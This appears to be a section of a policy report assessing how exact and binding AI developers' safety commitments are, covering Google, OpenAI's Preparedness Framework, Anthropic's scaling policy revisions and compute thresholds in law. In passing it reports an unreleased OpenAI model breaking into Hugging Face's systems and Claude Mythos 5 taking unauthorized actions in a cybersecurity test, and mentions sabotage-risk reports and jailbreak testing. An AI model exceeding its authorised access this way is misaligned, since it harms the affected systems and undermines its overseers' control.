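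Google had promised in Seoul to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to be open about how it was carrying out the commitments, except for dangerous or commercially sensitive details. It had also reaffirmed the White House promise of public reports on its models. Neither text set a date for the reports.

Safety researchers complained that the card was late and lacked detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI UK, accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google had first answered that the model was experimental, that the company had already tested it, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. In August it told *Time* that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked its models.

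Google has a defense if the commitments are read narrowly. It had promised to test before deployment, which it said it had done, and to be transparent, which it eventually was. On an ordinary reading, though, a model anyone can open in a browser has been deployed, and a safety report published weeks later is of little use to people already using the model. The commitments did not define "deploy", and no one had the authority to choose between the readings. Google's own framework didn't help, since Stelling and colleagues found no commitment in it to publish reports on its models.

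The parliamentarians' letter asked Google to be more exact by defining deployment as the moment when the public can use a model and by setting a timetable for its reports. Either change would have settled this dispute quickly.

The February 2026 summit in New Delhi did not supply these definitions. Companies made new voluntary commitments there about sharing anonymous data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages, but these did not change the Seoul thresholds.

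### What OpenAI's framework requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a text from December 2023, combines exact and open wording. It covers three kinds of ability: helping with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. For each, it describes two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", which matter only if the model could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

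Some of the thresholds are specific. A model is Critical for AI research if, for example, it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Before release, a model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards.

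The decisions in between are a matter of judgment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, weighs all the evidence and recommends whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can reverse the decision. Outsiders test the safeguards if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and good testers are available.

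Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, tried to separate what the framework requires from what it permits. They used a method from design research that classifies how strongly an object steers its users. A locked door prevents entry, for example, while a sign only requests that people stay out. They sorted passages by whether they demand, request, encourage or merely allow something, and compared the risks covered with 24 categories from academic research.

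Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework requests evaluation of some risks in a small minority of the categories, requires evaluation of none, and allows the chief executive to release a model against the group's advice. OpenAI had dropped the labels "low" and "medium" from the new version because they played no part in its work, and Coggins and colleagues read this as encouragement to release models with medium capabilities.

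The first finding is less damning than it sounds. In this scheme a demand is something that nobody can work around, and Coggins and colleagues note that the framework is only a PDF file. By that test no voluntary policy could demand anything, however exact its wording. Their objection is really to low obligation and low delegation. Their point about the chief executive's powers is stronger, though one detail is out of date. Citing a May 2024 announcement, they describe Sam Altman as a co-leader of the board's safety committee, but he left it that September.

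### The adjustment clause

Under the 2025 version, OpenAI may also lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

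If safeguards could be scored out of ten, OpenAI might have a score of eight when a rival releases a similar model with a score of three. OpenAI could then lower its score to four if it judged that this would barely change the total risk. A third company with the same clause could do the same. The least careful developer would therefore determine how far the others could lower their safeguards, although none would fall quite to its level.

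OpenAI argues that its own safeguards protect the world less once the same capability is available elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. Google's revised framework allows similar comparisons with competitors, and Anthropic's policy at the time had a comparable provision. Some researchers fear that such clauses will lower standards across the industry.

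This escape clause is better than those in most arms control treaties, because outsiders could at least check whether OpenAI had announced the change. But OpenAI alone judges whether the overall risk has risen, which is the most important condition. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided over the new version, and that several praised OpenAI for publishing it at all. OpenAI had previously said that it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk. That limit was crude, but an outsider could follow it more easily than the phrase "sufficiently minimize".

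### 2026: a model reaches the top threshold

In 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI's Astra model had reached, or nearly reached, the Critical threshold for cyber abilities before the company finished rewriting its safety framework. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, which was still in development. Eleven days later OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing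 AI models. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so.

OpenAI had promised to halt further development, and it halted some. According to Axios, it paused two weeks of one kind of training, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and suspended many projects involving Astra or cyber research until they could meet a tougher security standard. The framework doesn't define "further development", so it is unclear whether this was enough. The halt was to last only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, so the company could end it by writing and meeting its own standard. Still, the threshold seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI announced the problem before it was certain and gave up computing time it could have used. The Hugging Face break-in may have contributed as much as the wording, since OpenAI's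 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both as reasons for the tighter controls.

It is less clear who at OpenAI now applies the framework. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

OpenAI has since moved toward requiring an argument for safety in addition to its capability thresholds. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run this advanced. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI called that standard aspirational and was still developing a framework to codify it. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*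 describes how OpenAI began admitting outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November. They work on site, under protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing their findings.

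## Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 to 2026: exact triggers and their revision

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, and many other companies modeled theirs on it. It was unusually exact for a voluntary document, with numbered safety levels, tests at fixed intervals and a promise to stop if the company's safeguards fell behind its models. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the text eight times, leaving few of the original numbers in place. It logged what it changed, usually with its reasons.

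### What version 1.0 promised

Anthropic (2023) built its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. A chess program would be ASL-1, because it plainly couldn't cause a catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. ASL-2 models showed early signs of dangerous abilities, and Anthropic put Claude 2 at this level. ASL-3 models needed much stronger safeguards. A model reached ASL-3 if it could do either of the following, whether immediately or after further work costing less than 1% of its training:

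- make a deliberate catastrophe substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did;
- show early signs of copying itself and operating without people, which meant a 50% success rate on a list of tasks in the appendix.

Anthropic promised that before training an ASL-3 model, it would protect the weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them and governments could do so only at significant expense. It would release the model only if experts red-teamed it and found no risk of catastrophe. People in the field call these if-then commitments, meaning that if a model reaches a capability threshold, specified safeguards will be in place.

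Anthropic also said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the safeguards weren't ready. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement for the British government, called this perhaps the "most notable aspect" of a policy the company was adopting unilaterally. On measuring risk, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

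The pause could work only if the tests gave enough warning. Anthropic had to test every three months and whenever a model's "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as extra computing power, had quadrupled. The tests had to leave a sixfold margin. If a model trained with 100 units of effective compute passed, no model below 600 units should be dangerous, and the next test would come by 400. If the true margin were only threefold, a model could become dangerous at 300 units and Anthropic might not notice until 400.

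Anthropic ran the tests, interpreted the results and could rewrite the policy, so delegation was very low. Obligation is harder to rate because Anthropic put the pause promise in bold type and wrote "we commit", but also wrote that it would update the document as it learned more.

### Four lapses in the first year

When Anthropic brought out version 2.0 in October 2024, it reviewed its own record and found four places where it had fallen short of the letter of the policy. Anthropic (2026) still lists them on its page of policy updates:

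1. It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month limit.
2. It replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without amending the policy, which one reading of the text required it to do.
3. Some of its tests left out basic elicitation techniques, the methods researchers use to get a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
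4. In one area of risk, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk. The three-day lapse is the easiest to prove but the least important. Poor elicitation could matter a great deal, because a model that succeeds at 35% of the tasks on its first attempts might succeed at 55%, above the 50% threshold, when researchers let it reason.

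After completing a round of tests three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. An unkind reading is that the company loosened a rule after breaking it. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had made teams test often at the expense of testing well, and that they had used the extra three days to improve their elicitation. If so, testing on time would have met the commitment but produced worse information about the model.

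The sixfold margin failed instead because Anthropic had promised a number that it did not know how to measure. The company conceded that its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. Even the expert time that Kaplow says goes into writing a rule would not have been enough in 2023, because the science did not exist.

Version 2.0 did much more than fix the four lapses. The change log in the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes a general move away from detail.

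| Subject | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a model is safe enough | Results of tests chosen in advance | Any good argument that the model is far enough from the threshold |
| Time between full rounds of tests | Three months | Six months |
| Effort spent on elicitation | 1% of compute | As much as likely attackers would spend |
| Early signs of self-replication | Trigger ASL-3 safeguards | Prompt more testing |
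| ASL-3 safeguards | Specific controls | Outcomes that the controls must achieve |

Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and that detailed methods soon go out of date. It had also decided that self-replication ability at its original 50% threshold did not call for ASL-3 safeguards, although that threshold was the easier of the two ASL-3 triggers to check.

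Anthropic also broadened its escape clause. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organization GovAI, the company at first allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to press the US government for regulation.

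Version 2.1, in March 2025, removed another early promise shortly before Anthropic would have had to keep it. Anthropic had said it would define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below, so it had to publish ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model. It dropped this promise on the grounds that dangerous abilities don't develop in distinct levels, but kept part of the substance by adding new thresholds for abilities beyond ASL-3. In May, it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

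### The insider footnote

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote on the thieves that its ASL-3 security had to stop. The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees under a foreign government's control. The new one excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, so an insider had to meet only one of the two conditions to be excluded.

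| Employee who tries to steal the weights | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employee, acting alone | Covered | Covered |
| Very capable employee, acting alone | Covered | Excluded |
| Ordinary employee, working for a foreign state | Covered | Excluded |
| Very capable employee, working for a foreign state | Excluded | Excluded |

Anthropic called this a minor revision. On a plain reading, the new wording is clearer, but the promise is weaker because it no longer covers two kinds of thief.

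The company said it made the change because its main concern at ASL-3 was large numbers of people getting help with weapons from an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) than through theft. It also thought that so few employees could steal a model that they added little to the overall risk.

Even so, the timing was convenient for Anthropic, which activated ASL-3 safeguards later the same month and would then have had to meet the standard. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy at Anthropic, has since said that staff disagreed about whether the standard covered sophisticated employees with authorized access to the weights, and that stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available. If the standard did cover them, Anthropic would probably have had to delay its model or break its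 promise. The amendment settled the disagreement by specifying that the standard did not cover those employees.

Anthropic's promise to the White House of an "appropriately secure" environment was looser. The company could have stopped defending against sophisticated insiders without revising that promise, so outsiders would have had no change in wording to notice.

### Thresholds that became hard to apply

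Version 2.0 added a threshold for models that can do AI research, and version 2.1 split it in two. A model reached the lower threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". This is less exact than the familiar comparison to a junior employee makes it sound, because models and people are good at different things. A model might write a week's worth of code in an hour and then fail to notice that its results make no sense.

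On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming more difficult and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic instead published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, because it had promised one for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That promise was easier to apply because it compared a model with its predecessor rather than with a hypothetical colleague.

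Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the comparison to an entry-level researcher with a measure of how much a model could speed up AI progress. A model would cross the new threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers soon pointed out that this could mean doubling either the overall rate of progress or the amount researchers get done.

The two readings can give different answers. Suppose half of all progress comes from researchers' ideas and half from bigger computers. If AI doubles the researchers' output and nothing else changes, overall progress speeds up by only 50%. The model would then cross the threshold if it refers to researchers' output, but not if it refers to the overall rate of progress. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the overall rate.

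In version 3.4, in July, Anthropic dealt with a further problem. Without AI tools, progress might have slowed to half its old speed, and the tools might bring it back to normal. The tools would then have doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been without them, but nobody would see any acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, since the trend might continue. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

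Both clarifications made the threshold harder to reach. They may well express what Anthropic had meant all along, but they matter because crossing this threshold is one of the conditions for compulsory outside review. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

### Version 3.0 drops the pause

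Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that wording in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argued that risk depends on what all developers do. If one careful company paused while the others continued, it argued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This was close to a reversal, because the first edition had declined to use competitors' models as an excuse for Anthropic's own.

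Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3 protections. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that the industry be able to make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states couldn't use them to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan at that threshold is more modest and includes experimental security projects, monitoring of all critical AI development inside the company, and better red-teaming.

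Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can show its model is safe, but Anthropic has not yet matched them. It concedes that it often won't know enough about its rivals to tell whether these conditions apply.

Two new documents are meant to make up for the dropped commitment to pause. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that covers the dangers of its public models and some internal ones and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also keep a public Roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

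The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their decision depends heavily on a comparison with rivals, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve it. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that the public can't judge the report. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic has therefore delegated slightly more authority while loosening the triggers.

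In July, Anthropic adjusted its rules for Risk Reports. A report may now describe the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, because late changes were hard to include. The full text must now go to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

Williams and Freund also noticed that references to cyberattacks and to radiological and nuclear risks had disappeared from the policy without explanation. Anthropic had never made cyberattacks a formal category, but it had listed them as an ability it was actively assessing. Anthropic's separate legal compliance document does not replace the policy.

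### Karnofsky's case for fewer promises

Karnofsky led the rewrite. In 2023 he had helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, develop the idea of such policies, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He says he never expected the policies to produce a long voluntary pause. He hoped they would push companies to build safeguards in time, give governments tested practices to write into law, and help people agree on how dangerous the models were.

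Karnofsky thinks the old policy did some of this, and his best example is Anthropic's defenses against jailbreaks. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers, largely because the policy required strong protection. Engineers then had to build the filters into products and keep their running costs low, other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners that sold access to Claude had to run the filters too. Karnofsky doubts that so many busy people would have cooperated without a public promise behind the project. He isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

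He sees a more mixed record on security. The policy led to more hiring and to limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, which make it harder to steal a large file. But he worries that the focus on protecting weights distracted from duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

Karnofsky thinks the old approach would have done harm at the next safety levels. Most people understood it to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers, perhaps within two years. He saw no way to achieve this in time without stopping development, possibly for years. Staff could attempt projects that would probably fail, or make ordinary improvements and hope they wouldn't have to meet the requirement soon.

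This also put pressure on the people judging the risk. If they declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a pause that might badly damage the company. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to find that the models fell short of the thresholds or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

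Karnofsky also thinks pauses work badly when nobody can tell how dangerous a model is. Anthropic switched on ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects such periods of uncertainty to last a long time. He argues that a company that paused alone during one would look alarmist and that its competitors would see an opportunity. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future situation, but does not think anyone can describe that situation well enough in advance to promise a pause.

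Finally, he argues that under strict promises, employees who find a safety measure burdensome and ineffective will follow its wording and ignore its purpose. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals, and gives the example of a runner who does better by aiming for a personal best than for a world record.

Karnofsky's account of the jailbreak defenses is some of the best evidence in the AI cases that a promise changed what a company did, though he is an insider defending his own policy. It isn't clear that exact wording caused the change. Much of the work took place under version 2.0, which had replaced Anthropic's list of ASL-3 controls with broader outcomes. The target was fairly open, but the engineers had to reach it before the company could release its model. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, this suggests that obligation mattered more than precision.

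The same goes for Karnofsky's argument about distorted judgment. The pressure came from the consequence of crossing a threshold, and vague thresholds would have been even easier to argue away. Anthropic could have kept exact thresholds and attached a smaller consequence to them, such as a compulsory outside review. His case against committing to a pause is therefore stronger than his case against exact thresholds.

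### People who had relied on the promise

Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. He still thanked Anthropic for admitting the change before a model forced it to.

Mowshowitz relays a complaint from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Odysseus was bound so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. He had been asking them about an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not advance AI capabilities, and they offered the policy as the firmer promise. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it, but he says the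 company benefited for years from people's trust in it and should answer for that.

An old exchange shows how exact wording can mislead. A critic complained that Anthropic never made clear when it would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher there, replied that the conditions "are very clear" and quoted the sentence in bold type. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger maintained that he had said only where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Both men have a point, since Hubinger was talking about precision and Habryka about obligation. But a reader who sees an exact condition next to the word "commit" will naturally assume that the author is bound by it.

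Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people too strong an impression, but points out that it had always kept the right to revise the policy. He also says the rewrite took about a year of effort, so Anthropic could not change its promises at will. He has asked for more details of who promised what to whom. The critics mostly cite private conversations, which outsiders can't check.

In a second post, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic now promises only to make a good argument for releasing a model: "They decide what is a good argument." This is fair criticism of the release rules, but it leaves out the fixed schedule for Risk Reports and the promise to keep the current protections.

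Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first and warmed to it as they studied it. They believe that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they thought it could only keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They preferred the last, partly because relying on the escape clause would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its own models added little risk. They noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

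Their main reservation is that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, which they call "grading its own homework". They would have liked more promises that don't depend on what competitors do, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap or board approval before releasing a very capable model.

### The Roadmap's first eight months

The Roadmap brought back dates that anyone can check, which version 3.0 had otherwise reduced. Anthropic archives the old wording of each goal in *Previous goals* (2026). Seven goals had closed by 19 October 2026.

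| Goal | Original target | Result, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on keeping customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Study the cost of running key work on isolated networks | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Logged as met on 8 July |
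| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Test and train Claude systematically against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside bug hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic counts six of the seven goals as at least broadly met. Its evidence is strongest for the jailbreak goal. It compared an automated system with the people who had entered its reward program, using eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while people had taken weeks or months.

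Some of the other successes are less impressive. After the report on customers' data, Anthropic had to publish a new goal within six weeks or announce that it wouldn't. It chose the announcement, which kept the promise, but almost any decision would have done so. Similar wording in a goal due on 15 January 2027 requires Anthropic to publish proposals on the pace of AI development or explain why it hasn't.

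Anthropic postponed the study of isolated networks by four and a half months because it had moved the staff to other security work that it thought more useful. The team then concentrated on prototypes and did little on physical security. Anthropic had said it would try not to weaken a goal simply because it couldn't achieve it. Outsiders can see that the date moved, but they can't verify the company's reason.

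The retired goal concerned Claude's constitution, a document that sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. Anthropic admits that it red-teamed its arguments for the model's safety less extensively than it had planned. It also stopped routinely checking its training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The archive labels this goal "retired", but Anthropic missed at least part of it. Anthropic had also changed another part in July. It had promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal change, but the 90 days now start only when it deploys a model trained on the new text.

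A good score on the Roadmap doesn't show that the goals made much difference, because Anthropic chose goals that its teams thought they could reach. This is Downs and colleagues' selection effect as a deliberate policy. Karnofsky would answer that a reachable goal can still make people work harder, which may be true but can't be confirmed from the log. Anthropic will also hire a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but not the quality of the results.

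### Two pauses after the promise had gone

Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026, when its policy no longer contained a general promise to do so. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents became known in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic had removed cyberattacks, among other subjects, from the policy in February.

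On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced a further delay. Anthropic would postpone the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by six weeks or more, from November to January, according to a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security for the weights and better alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend). Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees toward such work. It will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

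The 14-day wait is an exact rule, and the delay resembles what the old policy would have required if safeguards had fallen behind. Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and by April 2026 its estimate was near zero. That month, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. Whether a few weeks in summer and six more in winter meet that condition depends on what he meant by "extended".

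Anthropic's conduct in 2026 supports Karnofsky's view that a company can slow down without having promised to. But the old promise was not necessarily useless, because the reputation Anthropic built on it may be one reason the company felt it had to act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, still calls a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In the passage on the delay, he gives a month for training to begin but no test that the new safeguards must pass first.

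## Numbers of computing power: OpenAI's 20% pledge and the training thresholds in law

Anthropic struggled with its later thresholds partly because things like the pace of AI research are hard to measure. Computing power, or compute, is much easier to measure, and both companies and governments have based commitments on it. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its compute to a single research problem. Three months later the US government began using a FLOP threshold to decide which developers had to report to it.

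### What "20%" could mean

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised to use "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on the problem over four years.

The phrase "secured to date" limits the pledge to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, perhaps including chips it had ordered but not yet received. This limit is easy to miss. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honor its promise of "20 percent of its computing resources", which sounds like a share of all the computing power the company would ever own.

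How the computing power would be divided over the four years is just as unclear. A source told *Fortune* that the Superalignment team never learned whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

OpenAI's figures show how far apart these readings are. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) measures the company's compute by the electrical power it needs, which was 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. If we assume that the 2023 figure is what OpenAI had secured by July of that year, and count only 2024 and 2025, its compute totals about 2.5 gigawatt-years, where one gigawatt-year means running a gigawatt of computers for a year.

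| Reading of the pledge | Owed in 2024 and 2025 (gigawatt-years) | Share of OpenAI's compute in those years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has each year | 0.500 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount, every year | 0.080 | 3.2% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount, every year | 0.020 | 0.8% |
| 1% of the 2023 amount for three years, the rest in the fourth | 0.004 | 0.16% |

The words "secured to date" rule out the first row. The other three fit the text, and the largest is 20 times the smallest. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so the real shares in the last three rows would be even lower.

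### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the July 2023 compute. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and staff could ask for extra chips in between, but the sources said OpenAI's leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Most of them thought the problem had worsened after Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the beginning. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left. The company did not respond to *Fortune*'s questions. In August, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that the staff working on the safety of highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16.

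OpenAI appears to have broken its 20% pledge, but the wording makes this hard to prove. If the pledge meant 5% a year, OpenAI would have owed only about 4% of its July 2023 compute by May 2024. If most of it was due in the later years, OpenAI would have owed almost nothing by then. The announcement also named two recipients. Its opening lines linked the 20% to the new team, but the body gave it to "the problem of superintelligence alignment" and added that many teams would contribute.

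In its answer to the senators, OpenAI interpreted the pledge more broadly than either of these readings. According to NDTV (2024), the company said it would keep its promise to put 20% of its computing resources into safety research over several years, and Altman posted that this meant "safety efforts across the entire company". OpenAI did not say how much it had used so far, though the senators had asked for a percentage if it was falling short.

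The original announcement described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If the existing work counts toward the 20%, a company that already uses 12% of its compute for safety has to add only another 8%. OpenAI could fairly reply that it never promised the whole amount to one team, but it did promise all of it to the problem of aligning superintelligent AI.

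The pledge was voluntary, and OpenAI was the only judge of whether it had kept it. The 20% figure made the promise sound precise without narrowing what it required, so the pledge's precision was fairly low on Abbott and colleagues' scale. OpenAI already had the quarterly budgets, so it could easily have fixed this by stating how many chip-hours were due each year and which kinds of research counted. On the loosest reading, nobody can say before July 2027 that OpenAI has broken the pledge.

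### The lines in law

Governments use compute thresholds to determine which models and developers have extra duties, not to set how much compute a developer must use.

| Law | Line for training compute | What crossing it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Developer reports its training plans and safety tests to the government | President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
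| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which brings further duties | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Developer has duties to publish and report | In force since January 2026 |

California's training threshold is ten times as high as Europe's. Both laws rank high on obligation, and much higher on delegation than any company's pledge. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

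The American order had little time to have an effect. The first publicly known model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It came out in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked, although the order also covered training still under way.

### How to estimate a training run

The basic sum multiplies the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the fraction of that speed the chips actually achieve (the utilization), and the length of the run in seconds. A common AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a company runs 10,000 of them at 40% utilization for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds, the total is:

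10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 million ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This model is above Europe's line and well below California's. An outsider who knew everything except the utilization, and guessed 30% to 50%, would get 1.6 to 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations and reach the same conclusion. With 50,000 chips, the same guess would give 0.8 to 1.3 × 10²⁶, so the outsider couldn't tell whether the model had crossed California's line, though the company could check its logs.

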